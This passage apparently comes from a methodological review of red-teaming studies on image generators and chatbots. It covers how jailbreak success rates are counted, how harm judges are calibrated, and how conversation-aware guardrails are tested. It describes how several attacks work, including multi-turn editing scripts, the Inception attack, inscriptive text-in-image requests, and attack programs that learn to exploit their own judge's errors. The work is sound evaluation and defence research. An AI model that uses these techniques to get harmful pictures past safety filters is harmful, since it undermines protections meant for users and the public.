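In the formulas below, y is the judge's verdict on one result. It is 1 for a harmful picture and 0 for a harmless picture or no picture. The function max returns the largest value in a list, so it gives 1 if any result in the list was a harmful picture.

| Success per | Formula | What the symbols count |
|---|---|---|
| Image | (y₁ + … + yₙ) / n | n image requests |
| Prompt with several tries | (1/N) Σᵢ max(yᵢ₁, …, yᵢₖ) | N prompts, k pictures from each |
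| Scripted sequence | (1/S) Σᵢ yᵢ | S scripts, each run once and judged on its last picture |
| Seed request | (1/K) Σᵢ max(yᵢ₁, …, yᵢₘ) | K seeds, m scripts for each |
| Conversation | (1/C) Σᵢ max(yᵢ₁, …, yᵢₜ) | C conversations of t turns, with every picture judged |

Suppose a tester writes four three-turn scripts for each of ten seed requests and runs each script once, producing 40 conversations and 120 pictures. Ten of the pictures are harmful. They come from eight conversations across three seeds, and six of those conversations end in a harmful picture. The success rate is then 8% per picture, 15% per conversation if only the final picture counts, 20% per conversation if any picture counts, and 30% per seed.

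Kharlapenko and colleagues report that in one run of an older attack program, 6.7% of prompts yielded a harmful image, but only 2.9% of images were harmful. For another program, they list a success rate of 17 out of 33 prompts (52%) by its original judge and 3 out of 990 images (0.3%) by their own stricter one. These two rates aren't directly comparable, because the unit changed along with the judge. If the 990 images came from the same 33 prompts, and the three harmful ones from three different prompts, the stricter judge's rate per prompt would be 9%.

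The per-image rate also depends on how a study treats blocked requests. If a service blocks 90 of 100 requests and delivers five harmful images and five harmless ones, its rate is 5% of requests but 50% of delivered images. A stricter filter can make a service look worse by the second measure.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

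1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Against the same guardrail, an attack with a 5% chance of success per image has a 14.3% chance (1 − 0.95³) of succeeding at least once in three tries and a 92% chance in 50 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in a published comparison of two attacks on a text chatbot. One attack had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%, but the first was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request and the second on a single response. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per response gives a 98% chance of at least one success. In their own experiment, they sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, a chatbot that had ranked among the safest in earlier tests, and sampled 50 responses to each at a setting that makes the output more random. At least one response was harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same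 chatbot, with a slightly different judge. A new attack scored on the best of many tries should therefore have to beat the success rate from repeating plain requests.

The formula gives the wrong answer for a whole set of requests if some are easier than others. Suppose one request in ten succeeds half the time and the other nine never do. The average chance is still 5%, but three tries succeed on only 8.75% of requests, not the 14.3% the formula gives, because the other nine fail however often they are repeated.

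Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, built this variation into a formula for text chatbots. They assume that the chances of success for different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. For a large number of tries N, the share of requests that succeed at least once is then approximately

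ASR@N ≈ 1 − c · N^(−α)

where c is a constant that depends on α and β. The larger α is, the faster the failures disappear. If α is 0.4 and half the requests have succeeded after 100 tries, about 80% will have succeeded after 1,000. If every request had the same chance, the figure would be 99.9%.

The researchers tested three attacks on two chatbots with 159 harmful requests. Their method used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which applies the repeated-tries formula to each request's observed rate, was off by 12 points. It treats a request that failed 100 times as one that will always fail. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows such a simple curve, so predictions far beyond the measured number of tries remain uncertain.

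Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of two attacks can reverse as the number of tries increases. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that adds machine-written text to the request initially had a higher success rate than one that only scrambles letters and capitals. By the 15th try, the scrambling attack had overtaken it, and after 1,000 tries it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the added-text attack.

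### Clustering in CoJ-Bench

Wang and colleagues report a success rate per script for all of CoJ-Bench and a "seed-level" rate, which they do not define, for 50 randomly chosen seeds. The calculation below assumes that a seed counts as a success if any of its scripts worked. The other obvious reading, one script per seed, fits poorly because all four seed-level rates are at least 23 percentage points higher than the rates per script.

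In tests on GPT-4o, 62.3% of scripts succeeded. If every script had the same independent chance of success, at least one would succeed for 99.9% of seeds with seven scripts (1 − 0.377⁷), which is about the average number per seed. The reported rate per seed is 86%. The rates for the other services are also lower than this calculation predicts, even if each seed had only four scripts, the minimum in the benchmark.

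| Service | Reported per script | Predicted per seed, 4 scripts | Predicted per seed, 7 scripts | Reported per seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 54.8% | 95.8% | 99.6% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 62.3% | 98.0% | 99.9% | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 32.5% | 79.2% | 93.6% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.6% | 72.5% | 89.6% | 60% |

Seven of the 50 seeds failed on GPT-4o. If scripts succeeded independently of one another, fewer than one seed would be expected to fail, so successes probably cluster on certain requests. For example, if every script failed for 14% of seeds, the scripts for the remaining seeds would need to succeed about 72% of the time to produce the overall 62.3%. Such clustering makes sense if a service filters some subjects more strictly than others, because all the scripts for a seed are meant to produce the same picture.

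Clustering also means that the benchmark's 1,070 scripts provide less evidence than 1,070 unrelated tests. The 95% margin of error on GPT-4o's 62.3% is somewhere between about 3 and 8 percentage points. It would be about 3 if the scripts were independent, and about 8 if all the scripts for a seed succeeded or failed together, as in a test of 150 requests, one for each seed. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, cites work showing that standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated sampling.

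### Four choices that move the rate

Testing only requests that were refused when asked plainly, as CoJ-Bench did, can understate how often an attacker succeeds. Suppose a service fulfills 80 of 200 harmful requests when asked plainly, and conversations then succeed on 60 of the 120 it refused. A study of only the refused requests would report 50%. An attacker who tried the plain request first and then a conversation would succeed on 140 of the 200, or 70%, with the conversations adding 30 of those percentage points.

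Keeping requests that are not really harmful inflates the rate instead. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had listed as violating OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that answering only one would clearly break the rules, while seven were borderline and two were acceptable.

The number of turns and queries an attacker gets also has a large effect on the success rate. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attack on text chatbots succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% with one, and credits the gradual steering of the conversation. But an attacker given five independent single-turn tries, each with a 35% chance, would succeed at least once 88% of the time. That figure would be lower if successes cluster, so steering may well have helped, though the comparison cannot show how much.

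Image tests have the same problem. On the UnsafeDiff requests, Inception's success rate fell from 28.7% to 19.0% when Zhao and colleagues made it drop refused parts instead of reworking them. But the full attack averaged 10.3 queries and the reduced version 4.0, so some of the difference may come from the extra tries. Extra tries don't explain Inception's lead over SneakyPrompt, which averaged 34 queries and succeeded on 10% of the same requests.

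The overall rate also depends on how a study combines categories. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10 of 100 violent requests and 14 of 20 hateful ones. Pooling the requests gives 20%, while averaging the two category rates gives 40%. With pooling, a change in the mix of requests could make a guardrail seem better or worse.

Success rates are also hard to compare across categories. In CoJ-Bench, the average success rate was 58% for animal abuse and 32% for child abuse. The services may guard more carefully against child abuse, but the annotators may also have written harder requests for it. Chouldechova and colleagues note that testers have no established way to make prompts equally difficult across categories. They consider such comparisons meaningful when the prompts reflect what people actually ask a service, because the rates then describe how often it fails in use.

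In a conversation, the tester must also decide what happens after a refusal. Suppose a service refuses each message in a four-turn script 20% of the time, at random. If a refusal ends the attempt, 0.8⁴, or 41%, of conversations reach the end. If the tester may resend each refused message once, the chance that a turn fails drops to 0.2², or 4%, and 0.96⁴, or 85%, of conversations reach the end. The gain would be smaller if the service consistently refused the same messages.

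### What changed when testers fixed the budget and the judges

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such choices matter for multi-turn attacks on text chatbots. The researchers ran five published attacks on the same 159 harmful requests and counted a request as a success if the chatbot gave a response that met the attacker's goal. They first ran each attack with its original settings and its own judge, allowing up to 50 exchanges with the chatbot. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts. Separately, they counted a success only if all three judges in the study agreed. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

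| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Equal budget, own judge | Original budget, all judges | Equal budget, all judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo's rate fell by only seven points, and it moved from fourth place to first. Its slight rise under the smaller budget could be due to chance. ActorBreaker lost more than half its successes when it could no longer start over with a new approach. Foot-in-the-Door depended much more on its judge, which was more lenient than the others. On GPT-5, its rate fell from 71.1% under the original conditions to 7.6% with both controls.

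Requiring agreement among three judges makes the attacks comparable, but it doesn't prove the strictest verdict is correct. The chosen limit of ten exchanges disadvantages attacks designed for long searches, so an attacker with plenty of time might still prefer X-Teaming to Crescendo. Zhang, Wei and colleagues present their benchmark as a way to compare attacks, not as an absolute measure of a model's safety.

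Another experiment compared two methods of writing the attack messages. X-Teaming's method follows a different prepared strategy in each run, while Crescendo's repeats one strategy with random variation. After up to 15 runs, the two had succeeded on a similar share of requests. Some of the benefit of an elaborate attack may therefore come from repeated attempts.

None of these percentages applies to image generators, but tests of image generators also combine different attacks, budgets and judges in a single rate.

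### Comparing conversations with single prompts

GPT-5's attack success rate in UniSAFE was 4.9 points higher for a four-turn conversation than for a direct request, but the conversation used four messages and the direct request used one. The difference would disappear if three more tries of the direct request succeeded on about one in fifteen of the targets where the first try failed.

Whether to give the direct request those extra tries depends on the purpose of the test. To learn whether context weakens a guardrail, a tester can reasonably compare one conversation with one request, since only the last message of the conversation is supposed to produce the harmful picture. To learn how an attacker could best use four messages, the fair comparison is between one four-message conversation and four separate attempts at the direct request. A study can report both comparisons.

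Research on text chatbots has compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks both by attempt and by query. *MultiBreak* (2026) tests both on the same harmful goals but counts a conversation of up to six turns as one attempt, like a single prompt. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) allows conversations of up to five turns and adjusts the single-turn attacks to use roughly as many queries. One of these single-turn attacks can revise its prompt up to five times, but the chatbot never sees the earlier versions. Since the more successful attack can change as the query budget grows, a study should also report success rates at several message limits.

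The usual formula for a confidence interval, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, breaks down in small tests when the rate is close to 0% or 100%. If none of 50 seeds succeeds, the formula gives a margin of zero, although the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 7%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, handles such cases better. For 43 successes out of 50, as in GPT-4o's seed-level result, it runs from 74% to 93%. When each seed has several scripts, a tester can estimate the interval by repeatedly drawing seeds at random, with all their scripts, and recalculating the rate each time.

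Using the same seeds for both methods makes a comparison more precise. Suppose that, out of 100 seeds, 20 succeed with both methods, 20 only in conversation, 8 only as single prompts and 52 with neither. The success rate is then 40% for conversations and 28% for single prompts. Treated as results from two unrelated groups, these rates differ by 12 points with a margin of error of about 13, so the difference could be chance. Comparing the results seed by seed reduces the margin to about 10, and the conversation has a measurable advantage. Readers can't do this calculation if a study publishes only the two totals.

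A report with enough detail might read as follows (the numbers are invented): "We chose 150 seed requests before testing and removed none. We ran one conversation of up to four messages for each seed, stopping at any refusal. For 60 seeds (40%, 95% interval 33% to 48%), at least one picture was harmful. We also tried each plain request four times, each time in a new session, and at least one attempt succeeded for 42 seeds (28%, interval 21% to 36%). The same judge rated every picture, and we publish the results for each seed and category."

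## How testers decide that an image is harmful

An attack's measured success rate depends partly on the judge, which is the person, classifier or model that decides whether an image is harmful. In September 2026, Kharlapenko and colleagues rescored the output of several earlier attack programs. One program succeeded on 73% of its prompts according to the kind of judge its inventors used, but on 7% according to a judge that Kharlapenko's team had checked against human labels. The study covers single prompts, but testers use the same kinds of judge for conversations.

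### Precision, recall and agreement

Testers can check a judge by comparing its verdicts with labels from people. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful pictures that the judge flags:

precision = correct flags / all flags

recall = correct flags / all harmful pictures

Kharlapenko and colleagues labeled 189 pictures from DALL·E 3 and found explicit nudity in 53. NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector, had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.08. It flagged about 6 pictures, of which about 4 were explicit, and missed about 49. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model given written criteria, had the same precision but a recall of 0.70. It flagged about 55 pictures, of which about 37 were explicit, and missed about 16. A guardrail looks stronger than it is when the detector misses harmful images, and weaker when it flags harmless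 ones.

The human labels are not perfect either, because people disagree. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of pictures that two annotators label the same way, but this can be high by chance when most pictures are harmless. A statistic called kappa corrects for that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two annotators each call 90 of 100 pictures harmless. If they assigned those labels at random, they would still agree on 82% of the pictures (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more.

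### Detectors, models and people

NudeNet searches a picture for uncovered body parts and gives each detection a confidence score. The tester decides which body parts count and how high the score must be. Xue and colleagues used a threshold of 0.6, while *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) used 0.8 because NudeNet raises many false alarms at lower thresholds. The list of body parts can matter even more than the threshold. *SHIFT* (2026) counts a picture as inappropriate if NudeNet detects any of nine exposed body parts, including feet, armpits and bellies, so an ordinary beach scene could count as a failure.

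Q16 covers a broader range of content. It uses CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text as lists of numbers. Q16 compares a new picture's numbers with stored reference points for acceptable and inappropriate content, then labels the picture according to the closest one. This is fast, but the label doesn't show which rule the picture breaks, and Q16's makers trained it on inappropriate content in general rather than on nudity.

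A vision-language model takes an image and written instructions, so a tester can describe exactly what should count as harmful. Kharlapenko and colleagues wrote criteria for each category and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to score images from 0 to 1. They revised the criteria after reviewing false alarms in small trial runs, then left them unchanged for the reported comparisons. A score of 0.7 or more counted as a possible violation.

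The choice of threshold has a large effect. On 582 labeled pictures, raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 increased Gemini's precision from 0.70 to 0.95 but cut its recall from 0.84 to 0.39. A threshold that suits one model may not suit another, even a newer one from the same company. At 0.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a recall of only 0.30. Some models also refuse to rate pictures, as GPT-4.1 did for 242 of the 582. A tester who recorded those refusals as "harmless" would understate the jailbreaks' success rate.

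People provided the labels for all these comparisons. Members of the research team sorted about 1,300 pictures into three groups: no violation or a weak one, borderline, and explicit violation. Only explicit violations counted as harmful. Where several people rated the same picture, Fleiss' kappa was between 0.46 and 0.57 for nudity, which is moderate agreement, but only 0.37 for graphic violence and 0.24 for hate. Some of the disagreement came from ambiguous pictures, such as those with a red liquid that might be blood.

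The annotators received very little guidance, whereas Gemini had detailed criteria, so some of Gemini's apparent errors may reflect different definitions of harm. The annotators also had a stake in the study's outcome. Hiding the source of each picture can limit this problem. In a small manual check, *SHIFT* hid from its annotators which version of the model had made each picture.

### Why a good judge for one service may be a bad judge for another

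The table compares five judges on nudity in pictures from DALL·E 3 and from Leonardo.ai, a more permissive commercial service. InternVL2 is an openly available vision-language model, and CLIP-NSFW is a classifier for sexual content. The last row is a baseline calculated from the human labels.

| Judge | DALL·E 3: precision | DALL·E 3: recall | Leonardo.ai: precision | Leonardo.ai: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
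| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| InternVL2 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Q16 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| CLIP-NSFW | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| NudeNet | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Flagging every picture | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

All five judges were more precise on Leonardo.ai. This is partly because more than half of the Leonardo.ai pictures were explicit, compared with 28% of those from DALL·E 3. If b is the share of pictures that are harmful, R is the judge's recall and f is the share of harmless pictures it wrongly flags, then

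precision = R·b / (R·b + f·(1 − b))

A judge's precision depends on the share of pictures that are harmful. A judge with a recall of 0.8 that wrongly flags 10% of harmless pictures has a precision of 0.89 if half the pictures are harmful, but only 0.30 if 5% are. A stronger guardrail lets fewer harmful pictures through, so a larger share of the reported successes are false alarms.

NudeNet's recall fell from 0.55 to 0.08, probably because DALL·E 3's own filters removed the most obvious nudity and left pictures that are harder for a detector to recognize. A change in the share of harmful pictures cannot explain the drop, because recall is calculated only from harmful pictures. Many researchers checked their judges on open models with few safeguards, which is weak evidence of how those judges perform on a commercial service.

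### Rescoring earlier attacks

*Automated Red Teaming for Text-to-Image Models through Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that its attack program, FGPI, succeeded more than 90% of the time within five rounds of prompt rewriting. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (Cao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports a 31% success rate on DALL·E 3 for its attack program, RPG-RT.

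RPG-RT uses a language model to write several versions of a prompt and sends them to the image service. A detector, NudeNet for nudity or Q16 for violence, is used to identify which of the resulting pictures count as successes. RPG-RT then trains the language model to favor prompts whose pictures the detector flagged. Because the same detector is used to score the attack and to train the language model, the model can learn to write prompts whose pictures trigger the detector without being explicit.

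Kharlapenko and colleagues used their calibrated Gemini judge to rescore the DALL·E 3 pictures from RPG-RT, the program mentioned earlier. NudeNet had counted 17 of 33 prompts as successful, but the Gemini judge found only 3 explicit pictures out of 990. Each successful prompt needed at least one flagged picture, so NudeNet must have flagged at least 17, and at most 18% of its flags held up. Repeated attempts may explain much of the difference. Each prompt had 30 attempts, so a false-alarm rate of 2.4% per picture would make about half the prompts look successful.

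The program whose success rate fell from 73% to 7% was an imitation of FGPI, tested on an open model with a filter. The success rate of a third program, Curiosity, fell from 100% to 0%.

Training with the old judges had also made the attacks less effective. When the researchers retrained all three programs with the calibrated judge, the share of explicit pictures rose from 0% to 13.0% for Curiosity, from 2.9% to 8.3% for the FGPI imitation and from 0.3% to 1.7% for RPG-RT. But when they made the open model's filter stricter, the rates for Curiosity and the FGPI imitation fell to zero. Some of the low rates therefore result from a stronger guardrail, not just a stricter judge. The same is true of the attacks SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt, which failed completely on DALL·E 3 even when scored by their own judges.

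The comparison with published rates is less certain than the rescoring, because Kharlapenko and colleagues describe their versions of the earlier attacks as best-effort reproductions. Xu and colleagues say that their code and data are public, but Kharlapenko and colleagues found nothing usable and rebuilt FGPI from its description. They had the code for RPG-RT, and their run of that attack on an open model reached 75%, close to the published 77%. For DALL·E 3, they lacked the ten prompts that Cao and colleagues had selected by hand, so they used 33 others. The fall from 31% to nearly zero may therefore reflect different prompts or changes to DALL·E 3 as well as a different judge. The fall from 17 successful prompts to at most 3 must come from the change of judge, because both judges rated the same pictures.

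### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

Kharlapenko and colleagues then tested their own attack program, RISE. It searches for general strategies that a language model can use to write many prompts, instead of rewriting one prompt at a time. Each prompt produced up to three pictures and counted as a success if at least one reached the threshold. The researchers then reviewed the results by hand. The table shows the best rates for nudity and the rates predicted by multiplying Gemini's rate by its precision on each service.

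| Service | Gemini's verdict | Predicted from precision | After human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.4% | 16.4% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 15.8% | 8.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 5.1% | 3.4% | 3.3% |

The prediction was close for two services and three points too high for DALL·E 3. That gap could be due to chance, since the precision figure for DALL·E 3 comes from only about 55 flagged pictures. It could also be a mild form of the problem with RPG-RT. RISE used Gemini's scores to choose its strategies, so it may have picked some that exploit Gemini's mistakes.

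RISE also had an advantage over its competitors because it was designed around the judge that scored all of them. Retraining the others with that judge made the comparison fairer, but they still did much worse on the stricter settings.

For other kinds of content, there were too many flagged pictures to review, so the researchers relied on the correction. On Nano Banana 2, Gemini counted 54.9% of the prompts for graphic violence as successes and 50.5% of those for self-injury. Its precision was 0.38 for violence and 0.93 for self-injury, so the corrected rates are

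0.549 × 0.38 ≈ 21% for violence

0.505 × 0.93 ≈ 47% for self-injury

Without the correction, the service seems about equally weak in both categories. With it, self-injury is clearly the bigger problem.

This removes false alarms but does nothing about violations that the judge missed. If a judge has a recall of 0.58, as Gemini did for self-injury on Nano Banana 2, the violations it finds are only 58% of the total. To estimate the total, a tester also has to divide by recall:

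estimated rate = flagged rate × precision / recall

For self-injury this gives 0.47 / 0.58, or about 81%. For violence, where recall was 0.75, it gives about 28%. These estimates are rough and probably too high, because a prompt that yields several harmful images counts as a success if the judge flags just one. But they show that correcting only for precision can leave the estimated success rate much too low.

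Human review has the same limitation if people see only the pictures a model has flagged. A tester can estimate what the model missed by having people label a random sample of the pictures it did not flag. The main nudity sample in the RISE study included extra pictures with high Gemini scores. This should not distort Gemini's precision, which is calculated only from high-scoring pictures, but it probably makes recall look better than it would be in a full run.

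### How averages can agree when verdicts do not

UniSAFE's results seem to contradict this. Lee and colleagues used three models as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B) and averaged their ratings. Each judge rated an output 1 for no harm, 2 for moderate risk or 3 for high risk, and refusals scored 0. Three people rated a sample of the same outputs. The correlation between the models' ratings and the people's was 0.962, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

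That correlation compares 20 average ratings, not ratings of individual pictures. Each average covers one of three tested systems on one of up to seven tasks, including tasks that produce only text. A high correlation means that the judges usually gave higher average ratings where people did, but it does not show that the judges and people objected to the same pictures.

Suppose three services each produce 100 pictures, and people find 10, 30 and 50 of them harmful. A judge also flags 10, 30 and 50, but half of the pictures it flags are ones people found harmless. Its totals have a correlation of 1 with the human totals, yet its precision and recall are both 0.5. Another judge flags only 5, 15 and 25 pictures, all correctly. Its correlation is also 1, although it misses half of the harmful pictures.

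UniSAFE shows signs of the second problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average rating was lower than the human average in all 20 comparisons, although the correlation between the two was 0.949. The judge models also produced different failure rates for some systems. For four-turn conversations with the open model SEED-X, the attack success rate was 2.2% according to Gemini, 27.6% according to Qwen and 39.0% according to GPT-5 Nano. The published 23.0% is the average of the three. SEED-X was much safer than GPT-5 in these conversations by Gemini's ratings, but less safe by GPT-5 Nano's. We can't tell which judge was closer to human ratings for SEED-X because the human check did not include it.

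Lee and colleagues conclude that any one of the three judges could reliably replace the full panel. That conclusion is reasonable for broad comparisons among the systems that people checked, but not for estimating how often a particular model fails.

A judge like Q16 can show that one setting produces less violence than another and still be wrong about most of the pictures it flags. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.943 between Q16's and GPT-4o's violence scores across various models and settings. In the RISE study, however, Q16 flagged about 104 of 130 DALL·E 3 pictures, while people found explicit graphic violence in only 25.

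The two studies also define harm differently. RISE counts a borderline picture as harmless, while UniSAFE counts a moderate risk as a successful attack. UniSAFE also instructed its annotators to ignore any educational or humorous purpose. One of its targets is a realistic fake wound on a film set. A judge following UniSAFE's rules should flag it, but a company that allows gore in fiction might not consider it a failure, and a more accurate judge would not resolve that difference.

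### Words inside pictures

Some pictures are harmful only because of the words in them. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) call a request for such a picture an inscriptive jailbreak. The picture might show an ordinary classroom with dangerous instructions written on the whiteboard. Filters trained to recognize violent or sexual scenes, including Q16, stopped few of these pictures. A tester who used the same kind of filter to judge images would miss them too, and would count successful attacks as blocked.

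Ying and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge because it can read writing in images. Its verdicts matched those of three volunteers in 92.5% of cases, with a kappa of 0.85. The ability to read matters for CoJ-Bench, where most of the scripts ask for written slogans. Human annotators judged those images, and using Q16 instead would probably have produced a much lower success rate.

A picture is harder to judge when its scene and the words shown in it are harmless separately but harmful together. For example, a crocodile in a pond is harmless to depict, and so is a sign saying that a pond is safe for swimming, but a picture of that sign beside that pond could lead someone to swim there and be killed. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*, wrote 1,400 prompts for pictures of this type and tested nine image models from that time.

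Liu and colleagues tested their AI judges on 482 pictures, half of which people had labeled unsafe. GPT-4o's judgments matched the human labels 74.3% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's matched 53.9% of the time, hardly better than guessing. They used GPT-4o for the main results, in which it judged 68.2% of the pictures that DALL·E 3 delivered to be unsafe.

GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 24% of the safe pictures in the check. If that error rate applied to every image model, even one that produced no harmful pictures would score about 24%. But the safest model in the study scored 7.4%, so GPT-4o's error rate must vary from model to model. Using a single correction for all nine models would therefore be misleading, and a tester would need labeled pictures from each.

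The same uncertainty affects the study's test of image filters. Q16 classified 65.0% of the pictures from hate prompts correctly, while a filter that let everything through would have scored 59.9%. In the other three categories, Q16's score was within about four points of what a filter that passed or blocked everything would have got. The "correct" answers appear to be GPT-4o's labels, since the overall share of unsafe pictures matches GPT-4o's average. If so, even a perfect filter would have lost points wherever GPT-4o was wrong.

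Testers have to judge the meaning of the text in an image, because a spelling check alone would miss harmful images. DALL·E 3 reproduced the requested text exactly in only 8.6% of pictures, but many of the misspelled versions were readable and harmful.

### Harm across a series of pictures

UniSAFE's model judges and human annotators were told to rate only the last picture of a conversation, although the model judges also see the three earlier pictures, the instructions and a description of the harmful target. This works for checking whether the final edit produced the target, but not for detecting harm that lies in the sequence.

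A judge that saw only the last panel of the hateful picture stories that Leng and colleagues tested would probably rate most of them harmless. Showing the judge every panel helps but isn't enough, since the best detector in that study recognized only 67.5% of the hateful stories. If 90% of a service's stories were hateful, that detector would flag about 61% of all the service's stories, not counting false alarms.

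More context can also mislead a judge. A judge that has been given the target description may see what the attacker wanted in an ambiguous picture. A tester could measure this by having the judge rate the same pictures with and without the description. The tester could also include harmless conversations with as many turns as the attacks and count how often the judge finds harm in them.

A tester can also ask for separate verdicts on the last picture, on each earlier picture and on the series as a whole. Suppose 20 of 100 conversations end in a harmful picture. In another 6, an earlier picture is harmful but the last is not, and in 9 more the pictures are harmful only as a series. The success rate is 20% if the tester counts only the last picture, 26% if the tester counts any single picture, and 35% if the tester also counts the series as a whole.

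## Testing guardrails that read the whole conversation

A guardrail that checks only the newest message can miss a harmful request spread over several. Researchers have tried several ways of having guardrails check more of the conversation, and the results vary widely. An added instruction stopped nearly every attack in a small test, while a check on session memory did little to stop the Inception attack. Most of these tests counted the attacks a guardrail stopped but not the harmless requests it refused.

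### What a guardrail could read

Suppose again that a service bans pictures showing a lighthouse and a sailing boat together. A user already has a picture of the lighthouse and now asks for a boat in the foreground.

A guardrail that reads the full history would find the lighthouse in one message and the boat in another. This helps when each message is harmless alone, as in the hateful picture stories. But the amount of text to read grows quickly if the service rechecks the whole conversation at every turn. For 20 messages of equal length, the guardrail would have to read 210 messages' worth of text (1 + 2 + … + 20) instead of 20. Earlier messages may also make a harmless new request look suspicious, or hide a harmful one.

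The service could instead check the joined prompt, the text that the memory or the chat model passes to the image model. This prompt is usually shorter than the conversation history and closer to what the picture will show. The check is impossible if the memory combines messages as numbers rather than text, and it fails if the image model draws something the text doesn't mention.

A third option is for the chat model to describe the picture it is about to make, so that it or another model can judge the description. This addresses edits whose result nobody has stated, such as a request to delete one word from a slogan. The service has to generate extra text before every picture, and the check depends on how accurate and complete the description is.

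A guardrail can check an edit by examining the old image together with the new instruction. It needs both when the harm depends on something in the picture that no message mentions, which is most likely with an uploaded photo. This requires a model that handles both pictures and text. Such a model costs more to run than a text filter and may refuse innocent edits to pictures with alarming subjects.

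### Asking the model to check its own plan

Wang and colleagues tested the third option on the editing scripts from CoJ-Bench. They think these scripts succeed because safeguards focus on the current message, and more on the request than on the picture it will produce. Their remedy, Think-Twice prompting, adds an instruction to describe the picture before making it, to decide whether it is safe to make, or to do both.

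They randomly chose 40 scripts that had worked on all four chat services and ran them again with each instruction. The table shows the share of scripts that failed.

| Added instruction | GPT-4V | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the picture | 3% | 0% | 55% | 48% | 26% |
| Decide whether it is safe | 90% | 95% | 93% | 98% | 94% |
| Do both | 93% | 98% | 98% | 100% | 97% |

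A description alone made almost no difference on the two OpenAI services, where 79 of 80 attempts still produced a harmful picture. The instruction to judge safety accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and adding a description to it stopped only five more of the 160 attempts. The models could apparently identify most of these pictures as harmful but did not check them unless instructed to.

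The 55% and 48% for Gemini are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues list a failure rate of 0% without any added instruction, but their sample included only scripts that had worked before. Some might have failed on a second run even without the instruction.

The test has two larger gaps. Its scripts were fixed, so no attacker tried to get around the new instruction. It also included no harmless requests, so an instruction that made the models refuse everything would have scored 100%. Telling a model to look for danger could plausibly make it more cautious with harmless requests too.

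Wang and colleagues put the instruction after the user's message because they could not change the companies' system prompts, the standing instructions that a chat model receives before a conversation. They suggest that companies put the instruction in the system prompt, where it might work better or worse than it did after the user's message. They also admit that writing a description for every picture is inefficient.

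### Defenses tried against Inception

Zhao and colleagues tested defenses against an attacker that reacts to refusals. Their simulated service, VisionFlow, already filtered inputs and outputs with OpenAI's moderation tools. They added a check on the memory, in which the same moderation model screened whatever the memory was about to pass to the image model. If the moderation model flagged that content, the service rejected the request.

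They also tried captioning each finished picture and running the text filter on the caption, reasoning that text filters are better developed than picture filters. The table shows how often Inception succeeded.

| Guardrails | VBCDE (100 prompts) | UnsafeDiff (30 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Text and picture filters | 32.3% | 28.7% |
| Both filters and the memory check | 27.7% | 21.3% |
| Text filter and caption check, no picture filter | 41.7% | 36.0% |
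| Both filters and the caption check | 26.7% | 24.7% |

On VBCDE, the extra caption check did slightly better than the memory check, which Zhao and colleagues call the most effective defense. With so few prompts, any one of these reductions could be due to chance. But both additions lowered the rate on both sets, so they probably helped a little. The memory check also slowed the attack, raising the average number of messages on VBCDE from 12.2 to 14.1.

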